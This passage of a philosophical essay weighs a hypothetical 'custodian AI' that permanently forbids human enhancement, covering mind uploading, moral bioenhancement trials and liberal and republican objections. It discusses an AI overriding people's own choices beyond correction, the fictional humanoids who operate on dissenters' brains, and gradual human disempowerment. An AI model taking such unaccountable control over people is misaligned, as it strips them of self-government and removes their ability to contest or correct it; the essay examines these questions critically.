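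Even if IIT is true, uploading could work on hardware other than ordinary computers. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Such a brain might need a physical part for each neuron and would probably be much less efficient than an ordinary computer. But even if this hardware supported a million times fewer minds, the largest estimate would still be 10^48 life-years.

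### Views that require a living body

Biological naturalists think that only the right kind of living system can be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends this view against the idea that computation is enough. One version starts from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's claim that living things differ from machines because they make and repair their own parts. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that even an AI that could anticipate events as well as an animal would not be a candidate for consciousness, because outsiders would have to build and maintain it. The same argument would apply to an emulation in a data centre.

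Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, call mind uploading "incoherent". They think experience is a fundamental part of reality, and that a separate subject exists only where a living system keeps itself apart from its surroundings by continually producing its own components. A computer does not do this, so they think expecting a simulated mind to be conscious is like expecting a simulated kidney to filter blood.

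A simulated kidney doesn't filter blood, but a simulated pocket calculator does add. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on what consciousness is. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) accept that a digital copy might not be conscious if consciousness depends on metabolism or electromagnetic fields. They argue that if it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, a computer that physically has the same organisation as the brain would be conscious, even if we call it a simulation. Anyone who denies this needs to identify what the computer lacks.

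Bekkers and Ciaunica do identify something, but they think it essential because of a theory of reality that few scientists share. "Incoherent" also seems too strong, since they allow that a non-biological system could be a subject if it built and maintained itself. They predict that a patient whose neurons were gradually replaced might feel their thoughts becoming foreign before experience stopped altogether. Chalmers's answer to Searle applies here too, because a brain that worked exactly as before could not register the strangeness. Their evidence from artificial limbs is also weak. One user compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body", but existing prostheses do not send the nervous system the same signals as real limbs, whereas the imagined chips would.

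### What behaviour cannot show

Hoel argues mainly against judging consciousness by behaviour. He begins with Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules in books to answer questions written in Chinese. Fewer than 18 per cent of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey thought the room understands Chinese.

Hoel and Johannes Kleiner have also published a proof that no experiment could count against input–output functionalism, the theory that a system's consciousness depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Refuting a theory of consciousness requires a case where the consciousness it predicts doesn't match the system's behaviour, and no such case is possible if the theory equates consciousness with behaviour. Hoel concludes that input–output functionalism is trivial.

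The proof is a good reason not to trust an upload just because it talks like the original person, but it does not apply to a faithful emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count a model as an emulation only if it reproduces the causal processes inside the brain as well as the behaviour. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably invent one, while an emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

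Kanai and Ma illustrate the difference with a circuit that has two internal values, which affect each other at the next step. A table listing the right output for every possible series of inputs would behave identically. But an experimenter who changed one of the circuit's internal values would change its later outputs in a predictable way, whereas the table has no such values. Theories that require the right internal causes can therefore distinguish an emulation from a table. Hoel's doubts about emulations depend on IIT, which he helped to develop and acknowledges may be false.

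### How close anyone is to emulating a brain

The first step is to make a connectome, a map of how all the neurons in a brain connect. Researchers photograph thin slices of a preserved brain with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. The table lists the progress Zanichelli and colleagues describe alongside approximate neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapping by late 2025 | Neurons in a human brain for each one here |
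|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 302 | About ten complete maps | 285 million |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | 860,000 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and a male nervous system | 610,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | 1,200 |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 of 16,000 neurons fully checked | 1 |

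Researchers have used the fly's connectome to simulate its whole brain, and the simulations correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming would respond. The mouse sample contains almost as many neurons as a fly's brain but is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain. The human sample is less than a millionth of a human brain.

Tracing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, tracing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The brain images would fill at least two billion terabytes before compression, though recent methods can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

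Running the model looks easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating each mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and up to 4 million operations a second. If human neurons needed the same, simulating a whole human brain would take up to about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and between 1.3 and 2.6 million gigabytes of memory. Roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025 would have that much memory, although moving data between so many chips fast enough would be difficult.

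The bigger problem is that a connectome leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Electron microscopes reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that affect how strong connections are and how easily neurons fire. Most models also leave out the chemicals that alter the activity of whole circuits, and nobody knows how much the brain's non-neuronal cells matter. Researchers could work out some of this by recording living neurons, but no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Biologists published the first worm connectome in 1986, and models of the worm's 302 neurons still reproduce only some of its behaviour.

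The rules by which connections between neurons change are especially important for uploading a person. An uploaded woman with the right connections but no learning rules might recognise her husband yet forget every conversation they had after the upload.

People who die before emulation is possible would need their brains preserved. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize to the company 21st Century Medicine for preserving a pig's brain so well that its synapses remained visible under an electron microscope. The method fixes the brain with chemicals that kill every cell, so it could help someone only if the structure that remains is enough to recover their mind.

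### Betting on digital minds

In 2023 Chalmers argued for about 25 per cent confidence that some AI would be conscious within a decade, according to *AI and Consciousness*. A faithful emulation seems more likely to be conscious than most AI systems, because it copies the organisation of something we know to be conscious. Someone might therefore give a faithful emulation a 25 per cent chance of being conscious, but think there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone will ever build one.

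On the total view, she would compare 10^34 years of biological life with 10^54 years of emulated life. If unconscious years count as worthless, the emulated years are worth 0.25 × 0.01 × 10^54 on average, or 2.5 × 10^51, which is still about 10^17 times as much as the biological years. Her doubts would matter more if the numbers were closer. If a city could support either a million people or five million emulations, she should choose the emulations only if she were more than 20 per cent confident that they would be both faithful and conscious.

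Bekkers and Ciaunica reject this reasoning because they put the chance that a machine is conscious at about zero, and they worry that people will waste care on machines at the expense of living beings. But the calculation reverses only if the chance is below one in 10^18, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a theory of consciousness.

A better objection is that the average describes an outcome that could never happen. If emulations on a given kind of hardware are either all conscious or all unconscious, filling the universe with them is a single bet. Even if engineers could build faithful emulations, someone who was 25 per cent confident that they would be conscious would be accepting a 75 per cent chance of a universe in which nobody is. The total view ranks populations but does not by itself require people to maximise the average when they gamble, so someone could accept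 it and still refuse this bet.

Avoiding the risk of a future without conscious people would not require a permanent ban. If biological people kept a tenth of the universe's resources and emulations had the rest, the civilisation would keep about nine-tenths of the expected value, and some people would be conscious whichever theory of consciousness was true.

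## Whether people can be made morally better, and what is lost if they are not

The ban would also stop people from improving their characters by biological means. Moral enhancement means making people better motivated or better at moral judgement. Parents, schools and religions have always attempted it, and a custodian AI could let them carry on, but it would forbid moral bioenhancement, which uses drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation. The best-known argument for bioenhancement is that humanity may not survive without it, but that argument looks very different if an AI already keeps everyone safe.

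### The argument from survival

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) start from the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. A life continues only while many conditions hold, and the loss of one can end it. Killing a woman therefore takes away all the good years she had left, whereas pulling her out of a river supplies only one of the many things she needs to enjoy them.

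The bioethicist John Harris thinks the claim is absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he points to Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and to the vaccines that ended smallpox. Persson and Savulescu answer that people can save lives on this scale only when those lives are already in danger. Eradicating smallpox took a worldwide campaign from 1967 to 1977, while someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill hundreds of millions much faster. They are probably right, but their argument works without the comparison if a few people could do enormous harm and nobody could reliably stop them.

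Persson and Savulescu's next premise is that human morality evolved for small groups whose members all knew each other and, with only simple tools, could not affect distant places or the far future. We still care much more about our families and the next few years than about strangers and later generations. Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined. They quote Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as the wars of a typical tribal society. But a single war could now kill everybody.

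Technology also gives this power to more people. In the middle of the twentieth century, only a few states had nuclear weapons, but Persson and Savulescu think millions of people may be able to destroy life on Earth this century, for example with engineered viruses. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to do so, there would be 80 such people in a world of eight billion.

The last premise is that moral education works too slowly. Persson and Savulescu think people have improved little morally since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has advanced. One reason is that people who know what is right may still not want to do it enough to overcome their selfishness or their dislike of outsiders. Altruism and a sense of justice seem to have a biological basis, since identical twins tend to be alike in both. Persson and Savulescu conclude that we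 urgently need to look for biological ways of strengthening these traits, though they admit such methods may come too late.

Harris finds a serious gap in this argument. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that moral enhancement would have to reach everyone, but also that it would reduce malevolence without eliminating it. If it reformed nine-tenths of those 80 people, eight would be left. It would also do nothing about asteroids, new diseases or well-meaning people who make terrible mistakes, so Harris would rather make people cleverer. Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient, and that we can pursue it while also making people cleverer.

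### Changing one's own motives

In *Moral Enhancement*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2008) defends the much more modest claim that people may sometimes use a drug to weaken their own bad motives. He imagines a man, Smith, who has what Douglas calls counter-moral emotions, such as a strong aversion to a racial group or a tendency to fly into violent rages. A pill would weaken these emotions, leave Smith with better motives overall and have no side effects. Smith takes it freely and for good reasons. Douglas doesn't say that anyone has to take such a pill, or that humanity's survival depends on it.

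Many objections to enhancement have little force against Smith's pill. A cleverer Smith might take somebody else's job, but other people usually gain when a man becomes less violent or less racist. Sandel's complaint that enhancement shows a failure to accept what we are given is also weak here, because Smith ought not to accept his racism.

Douglas considers whether other people would take advantage of someone with better motives. Two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catch. Jim is selfish and knows Jack's motives. If Jack is honest, keeping to the limit is worth 10 to Jim and breaking it is worth 11, so he breaks it. If Jack is certain to overfish, the stock is in such danger that keeping to the limit is worth 5 to Jim and overfishing is worth 1, so he keeps to it. Jack's honesty therefore makes Jim behave worse. But if Jim valued the future stock a little differently, keeping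 to the limit alongside an honest Jack might be worth 10 and breaking it 9, and Jack's honesty would then lead Jim to keep to it too. Douglas sees no reason to expect more cheating overall.

### The freedom to fall

Harris also objects that moral bioenhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks virtue depends on that freedom, because "There is no virtue in doing what you must." On this view, a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would stop people from doing harm but would not make them good.

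Persson and Savulescu reply that moral bioenhancement leaves people free whether or not earlier causes determine everything they do. If choices can be free even when earlier causes determine them, an enhanced woman who reliably does what she thinks right is as free as one who has always been kind. If free choices cannot be determined by earlier causes, no drug could fully control them. This second argument overlooks the possibility that a drug might remove whatever had left people's choices open. But the first is convincing for treatments that strengthen sympathy, because a sympathetic person still acts for reasons. Douglas adds that Smith may become freer, since his rages will no longer interfere with doing what he thinks he should.

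Persson and Savulescu have also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's mind and intervenes only when somebody is about to commit a grave wrong, such as murder, torture or rape. It then changes the person's mind without their noticing. Harris compares this to slavery. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still steal small things and cheat on their taxes, and that the freedom to torture a child is worth almost nothing compared with what the child would suffer. They don't call the machine a moral enhancement, because it blocks bad acts without improving anyone's motives. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017), Pugh thinks that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong matters more than people behaving well.

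A custodian AI that prevents murder already limits the freedom to fall, much as the God Machine does. If it also forbids Smith's pill, it takes away his choice between staying as he is and becoming better. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it stopped people from choosing to try to be good. Taking the pill is one way of trying, so someone who shares Harris's concern for freedom has a reason to let Smith take it.

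### Disagreement about what counts as better

People also disagree about which motives are good. Some philosophers think it is best to act on correct reasoning, others from sympathy. The same change can also improve one person and not another, since more sympathy would be good for a callous landlord but not for a nurse already overwhelmed by it. Douglas avoids much of the disagreement by focusing on emotions that almost every moral view counts as bad.

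Harris doubts that any drug could weaken only racist aversions. A drug that weakened strong aversions in general might also weaken the horror we ought to feel at someone who tortures people. Racism also rests partly on false beliefs, which education can correct.

*Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* shows how hard it can be to say whether a change is an improvement. In this placebo-controlled trial with 180 adults, people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin reported more guilt and shame about deliberately harming someone. They were also less willing to approve of harming one person for a greater good. A utilitarian who would sacrifice one person to save five would say the hormone made their judgement worse, while many followers of Kant would say it improved.

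This disagreement is a good reason not to force moral enhancement on everyone. Slave-owners in the eighteenth century might have called a drug that made people obedient a moral improvement. The disagreement is a much weaker reason to stop a man from treating a temper that he and everyone around him wish he didn't have.

### What the experiments have found

Oxytocin, which helps to bring on labour and release breast milk, was once the most promising candidate for a drug to make people morally better. In a famous 2005 experiment, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had people play a trust game. As *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes it, one player hands over some money, the experimenter triples it, and a second player decides how much to give back. Players who had inhaled oxytocin handed over more.

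Later studies did not confirm the original finding that oxytocin increases trust. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, recount that six studies had failed to replicate it by 2015. The original study's senior author then helped to plan a large replication, published in 2020, which also did not support the claim. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, twice failed to reproduce another result, in which people on oxytocin were more willing to leave an envelope of private information open. A meta-analysis cited in *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* found that oxytocin raised people's trust in members of their own group but not in outsiders. If this is right, the hormone might strengthen the partiality that Persson and Savulescu want to reduce.

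Drugs that act on serotonin have a clearer effect. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one dose of the antidepressant citalopram. Each volunteer made 172 choices between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of mildly painful electric shocks, which would go either to them or to a stranger. One choice, picked by computer, took effect at the end. Leaving aside an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, Crockett and colleagues modelled the value of switching from one option to another as

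(1 − *κ*) × Δ*m* − *κ* × Δ*s*

where Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks and *κ* (kappa) measures how much the person minds causing pain. Someone with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a small profit, and someone with a *κ* close to 1 would give up a great deal to prevent a single shock.

People on the placebo needed about 44p to give a stranger one more shock, and people on citalopram needed 73p. But the amount they needed to take one more shock themselves rose almost as much, from 35p to 60p. Citalopram made people more reluctant to hurt anyone, including themselves, but did not make them put others first. In a second experiment with 86 volunteers, levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed the extra concern that people usually showed for the stranger. People on levodopa chose to give the stranger an average of ten more shocks than people on the placebo.

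Methylphenidate, which does little for healthy people's thinking, may make them more honest. Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond attention*, asked 151 adults to roll a die 25 times in private and report the results, with £1 at stake on each roll. Honest players would win half the time on average. People on a placebo reported winning 61 per cent of their rolls and people on methylphenidate 53.7 per cent, so the drug removed about two-thirds of the excess. Another attention drug, atomoxetine, had no significant effect. Methylphenidate did not significantly increase how much of £20 people gave to charity. If the result holds up, the drug improves one kind of behaviour rather than character in general.

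The effects of brain stimulation are smaller still. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) passed weak alternating currents through the scalp to synchronise two brain regions while people decided how to share money with a stranger, in runs of about seven minutes. Participants made the more generous choice 16 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent under sham stimulation and 14 per cent under a current of a different frequency. The increase appeared mainly when the stranger would end up with more money than the participant. The review *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* describes a meta-analysis of direct-current trials that found small improvements in empathy. It notes that such effects are usually short-lived and vary a lot from person to person.

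Psychedelics are the most likely of these treatments to have lasting effects, but the evidence for moral improvement is thin. In *The phenomenology of psilocybin’s experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, people reported more lasting benefits after psilocybin than after a placebo, including more altruism. A third of the 39 participants ranked the experience among the five most meaningful of their lives. But these results were self-reported, and most participants could probably tell which drug they had taken. The review *Catalyst for change* includes a trial in which psilocybin increased people's emotional empathy but did not change their moral decisions. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, describe the evidence from placebo-controlled trials as limited.

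Nobody has yet shown that a drug or device makes people morally better in general and permanently. Most of the experiments measured one kind of choice within hours of a single dose, and a person could refuse to shock a stranger in a laboratory and still neglect his children. Banning the methods available in 2026 would therefore prevent very little moral improvement. As with intelligence, though, a permanent ban would also rule out any methods a far more capable AI could devise, and the failure of a nasal spray is weak evidence about whether those would work.

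### When an AI already keeps the peace

Persson and Savulescu proposed improving people's motives as a protection against weapons. A custodian AI that controls the weapons and the laboratories provides that protection itself, so the 80 people who would like to kill everyone can't do it. Moral enhancement might be needed more in an open future, if people there had more power to harm each other.

The ban might also permit help for the most dangerous people. If doctors regard a psychopath's lack of sympathy as a disorder, raising the psychopath's sympathy to the ordinary human level would be treatment, which the AI could allow. Persson and Savulescu give the example of hormone drugs that reduce paedophiles' sex drive and make them less likely to abuse children.

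People under the ban would mainly lose the chance to have better characters and relationships. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, Douglas suggests that morally enhanced people might be less prejudiced and make better friends and partners, and that improving oneself morally may be good in itself. An AI can stop a father from hitting his son, but the boy may still grow up afraid of his father's moods. Excellent counselling from the AI would be enough for many fathers. Those who had tried everything else, and their families, would lose most from the ban.

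Unlike some of the advantages of a higher IQ, these gains would not cancel out if everyone had them. A child with a more patient father is better off even if every other father is more patient too.

Some people think that a virtue is worth less if it comes from a pill. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* that this is plausible only for certain kinds of moral enhancement, including some of the more speculative ones. Even where it is plausible, a boy benefits from his father's patience whether or not his father earned it.

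Perhaps few people would use moral bioenhancement if the AI allowed it. In a survey about enhancing nineteen traits, cited in Douglas's reply, people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. Callous people may also be the least likely to want treatment. If so, we would lose much less from a ban on voluntary moral enhancement than we would expect from imagining everyone becoming kinder.

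### Better values without better brains

Better motives might also lead humanity to better values, which could matter far more if people decide what happens to other planets and stars. MacAskill is fairly optimistic about the long-run future. He thinks the best futures are much more likely than the worst because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu accept his point about motives but not his conclusion. They argue that people pursuing small benefits for themselves and their families can do great harm to others without wanting to, and can also do it by mistake.

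Persson and Savulescu also discuss what MacAskill calls value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. The future would probably go better if longtermist values became locked in, but they think this is unlikely while people remain as partial as they are now. Longtermism requires people to care about generations they will never meet, and MacAskill says even he took a long time to accept it. Persson and Savulescu therefore think safeguarding the future will require moral enhancement, including bioenhancement, and perhaps cognitive enhancement.

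If they are right, the ban could do far more harm than leaving some people bad-tempered. Suppose the AI let people decide how to use a thousand star systems. If ordinary people had a 10 per cent chance of using them well and more impartial people had a 20 per cent chance, the ban would halve the expected value of that decision, assuming that using them badly was worth nothing. But if the AI made all such decisions itself, people's values would affect little beyond their own lives, and the loss would be much smaller.

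However, people have already changed their values a great deal without changing their biology. The generations that abolished slavery had much the same genes as those that practised it. Harris says education, public disapproval and new laws have dramatically reduced racism in the last hundred years. Persson and Savulescu suspect that tolerance is often only a façade, and point to the killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s.

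Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) offers an explanation for both the progress and the relapses. They argue that humans evolved to respond flexibly to their surroundings, so people tend to shut out strangers when they face disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, and can extend their moral concern much further when they are safe and prosperous. If this is right, a custodian AI that ended war, plague and poverty would give people the best conditions for moral progress they have ever had.

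The custodian AI would also give people time to learn, perhaps a billion years. Persson and Savulescu think education is too slow because a catastrophe might come first, but the AI would remove that time limit. Two centuries were enough for slavery to go from being legal in much of the world in 1800 to being illegal almost everywhere.

Time might still not be enough, because children would go on being born with the same tendency to favour their own group, and each generation would have to learn to overcome it. Slaves could rebel and publish their life stories, and women could march for the vote, but people who will live in a million years can't do anything to make us care about them. Perhaps no amount of teaching would lead most unenhanced people to give them equal weight.

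Whether that would be a loss depends partly on how impartial people should be. Some partiality may be one of the goods bioconservatives want to protect, and a mother who cared no more for her daughter than for a stranger would not seem morally better. Persson and Savulescu want to weaken family ties only where they lead to unfair favouritism, and good laws can discourage much of that.

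## Whether it matters that an AI does the forbidding

Someone who expects little from longer lives, sharper minds or kinder characters can still object to an AI deciding that nobody may have them. The ban takes away both enhancement and the choice of whether to use it, so even a person who would have turned down a treatment that let them live to 900 loses that choice.

### Three societies with the same lives

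We can separate the two losses by imagining three societies in which people live the same lives. In the first, nobody discovers how to enhance people. In the second, enhancement is available to everyone, but everyone decides against it. In the third, an AI forbids enhancement, but nobody would have wanted it anyway. Each society has a potter who makes the same bowls, has the same happy marriage and dies of a stroke at 84.

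None of the potters is enhanced, so any difference in how well their lives go must come from whether they had a choice. A hedonist will see no difference, because they all feel the same. A philosopher who counts autonomy as part of a good life will think the potter who declined did slightly better, because the limits of her life were partly her own decision. The other two never had that decision to make. The potter in the world where nobody discovered enhancement was merely unlucky, but the potter under the AI has somebody to blame, because the AI would have used force against her if she had tried to live differently.

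Losing the choice is probably a modest harm to people content with ordinary lives. The potter under the AI might give up a few months of life to live where people decide for themselves, but hardly twenty years. A real ban would do more harm than the one in this example, because some among billions of free people would certainly want to live to 200.

### The kindly master

The liberal case against the ban goes back to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859), "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill thought that society may stop people from harming others, but not from harming only themselves. A woman of sixty who slows her own ageing harms nobody else, so by this principle an AI should not stop her for her own good. Mill made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, since a slave gives up the freedom that justified the choice. A liberal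 could forbid people to merge permanently into a planet-wide mind for the same reason, but the exception doesn't cover slower ageing, which would give people more years in which to choose.

Under the ban, the AI declines to help and also stops willing doctors from treating willing patients. Patients can refuse an operation but can't make a surgeon perform one, which would be a good defense of the AI if it only declined to help.

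Republican philosophers, who take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome, object to the AI's power to impose a ban as well as to the ban itself. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares three views of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle makes me unfree only if it stops me from doing what I want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He thought a free person needs every door open, including the ones she will never try. Pettit adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes. A slave whose master lets him do as he pleases is still unfree, because he depends on the master staying kind. Natural limits, by contrast, restrict what people can do without putting them under anyone's control.

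In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that a superintelligence's power would make us its slaves even if engineers made it care about us. He compares us to pets, which are still pets when their owners are kind.

But this argument counts against the custodian AI whether or not it bans anything. If the AI lifted the ban and kept its power, people could live to 1,000 and still be dominated. Domination therefore adds to the loss from the ban only if people in the open future would control their AI. If they would not, the two futures are equally bad in this respect. Pettit allows that interference can matter when two regimes dominate people equally, and the open future would then be better because its AI forbids less.

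Pettit thinks a state can avoid dominating its citizens if they share control of it equally. People who dislike a law should be able to see it as tough luck, rather than the work of a power that is hostile or indifferent to them. A woman refused anti-ageing treatment by an elected government could sue, campaign and vote, but under the custodian AI nothing she did would make any difference. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that better institutions could solve this, because citizens can't effectively contest decisions they can't understand. He also cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule.

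Rost thinks the most promising defence of an AI's authority comes from Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. A custodian AI could have an excellent record on peace and medicine, but it would have none on enhancement, because the ban leaves no enhanced people to compare with the unenhanced.

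Consent could also make a difference. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who controls the team's training but does not disempower the players, because they agree to it. A generation that had just survived a terrible war might agree to the ban in the same way. Their great-grandchildren would not have agreed to it, and unlike the players, they couldn't leave.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny challenges the emphasis on domination, arguing that our deeper complaint is against being made inferior to other people. Pettit (2026) responds in *Domination and Subordination* that slaves lacked freedom no matter how much their masters let them do. If Kolodny is right, the same ban might be less objectionable coming from an AI than from a human dictator, because no human would rank above any other.

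### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) describes kindly masters of this sort. Mr Underhill sells household androids. Robots called humanoids arrive from another planet with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. One asks Underhill to sign over his property, and when he refuses, it replies, "You have no choice, really." Another stops him for running a red light and explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings. The humanoids soon forbid everything that might hurt anyone, and they operate on the brains of people who resist.

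Sledge invented the humanoids after his discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet. He tries to stop them and fails. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* recounts that after surgery he is cheerful and remembers nothing, and that the humanoids blame his opposition on a brain tumour. Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson’s With Folded Hands* quotes Underhill hurriedly assuring a humanoid that he is "perfectly happy, under the Prime Directive", so that it won't operate on him too. At the end Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

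People in the barred future are much better off than Underhill. They can drive, work and do research, while much of the story's horror comes from his having nothing to do. His assurance that he is happy is more relevant to their situation. No humanoid has operated on him, but he already watches what he says, like the slave in *Digital Domination* (2025) who adjusts his behaviour to suit a master who never actively interferes. If people under a custodian AI said they didn't miss enhancement, we could believe them only if they could safely have said the opposite.

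The humanoids treat unhappiness by altering people's minds. A custodian AI that applied its ban consistently could not use surgery to make its critics contented, so the ban might have protected Sledge. But the AI also decides what counts as treatment, and it could allow the same operation by classing it as the removal of a tumour, which is ordinary medicine.

Williamson traced the feeling behind the story to his early childhood, when adults tried to protect him from the dangers of frontier life. A permanent ban would differ from that kind of protection because people could never outgrow it, as children eventually do.

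### Welcoming the result and rejecting the rule

Some of the goods bioconservatives value would survive the ban. People could still live the kind of life Kass defends, and they would remain enough alike to treat each other as equals, although they would all be subject to an AI.

Goods that depend on choice, such as self-restraint, would do less well. People who cannot enhance themselves show no self-restraint by staying as they are, just as a person with no food is not fasting. Anyone who agrees with Harris that virtue requires the freedom to fall should accept this too.

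It is less clear that the ban would teach parents the humility Sandel wants them to learn. They could not choose their children's traits, but they would know that the AI could have let them and had decided not to. That makes a child's traits seem less like a gift and more like the result of a policy. The AI would also have the kind of one-sided power over everybody that Habermas objected to in parents who design a child.

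A bioconservative can therefore be glad that people remain human and still object to the rule that keeps them that way. She might prefer something like the Amish arrangement. The Amish do without many modern technologies, but their young people decide as adults whether to be baptised into the church. Most choose baptism, and their restraint is their own because they could have left.

### Whether people could hold the line themselves

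The opposite argument is that free people would never keep to such a limit. A cyclist who would rather race without drugs may take them if her rivals do, and parents who would rather not alter their children's genes may feel the same pressure. Even if nearly everyone agreed to stop, one country could gain by carrying on. Rost notes that the principle of leaving power at the lowest effective level supports a higher authority when existing institutions cannot handle a problem.

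A human agreement would also have to last. If it had a one in a thousand chance of collapsing in any century, its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting a million years would be about one in 22,000. Someone who thinks losing our humanity would be a permanent disaster has a serious reason to want a more reliable guardian.

However, this is an argument for an outside enforcer, and the enforcer need not also make the rule. Cyclists can agree to drug tests, hire someone else to run them and change the list of banned drugs later. Similarly, people could ask an AI to enforce a limit they had chosen and keep the power to repeal it. They might then repeal it foolishly, and a bioconservative has to decide whether protection against that is worth giving up self-government.

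### Whether people have much control now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and governments without a sudden takeover. The AI researcher Beren Millidge replies that almost everyone already lives without such influence. An ordinary worker has no influence over recessions, new technologies or what the next generation will believe, and her vote almost never decides an election. Most people are reasonably happy anyway, because they care far more about their families, friends and hobbies than about steering civilisation. He therefore doubts that they would mind much if AIs replaced the bankers and officials who affect their lives now. Edge's essay *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* similarly predicts that a world of machine-run corporations "won't be that different for humans".

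Millidge is probably right that many people would hardly notice the loss of humanity's collective power. But he also points out that nobody today controls the economy, technology and culture at once. People without influence can benefit when others force a change, as most women did when campaigners won the vote, but no campaign could succeed under a permanent ban.

The ban also affects parts of life that people do partly control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. A woman under the ban could still plan a wedding or build a school, but she could not make living to 150 a goal.

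Millidge lists ageing and inherited intelligence among the things people cannot control now. Enhancement might give them that control, so his argument counts against the ban as much as for it. His hopeful picture of life under AIs also assumes people get these technologies. He imagines trillions of humans and their transhuman descendants, effectively immortal and able to upload themselves, living on perhaps a billionth of the stars.

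### A ban that could turn out to be a mistake

People who are unsure whether enhancement would be good have a reason to keep their options open until they know more. Economists call the benefit of doing so option value. A permanent ban gives up this benefit, because nobody can correct the ban if it proves mistaken. Allowing enhancement can also close off options, since people who had merged their minds or let the last unmodified communities die out might be unable to go back.

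Suppose someone gives the transhumanist view a 20 per cent chance of being right and the bioconservative view 80 per cent. The table shows how she might value four policies under each view, with extinction set at 0.

| Policy | If transhumanists are right | If bioconservatives are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 30 | 60 | 54 |
| Permission, after which everyone changes irreversibly | 100 | 30 | 44 |
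| Individuals may opt in, and many stay as they are | 80 | 50 | 56 |
| A century's ban, then a review that finds the right answer | 95 | 60 | 67 |

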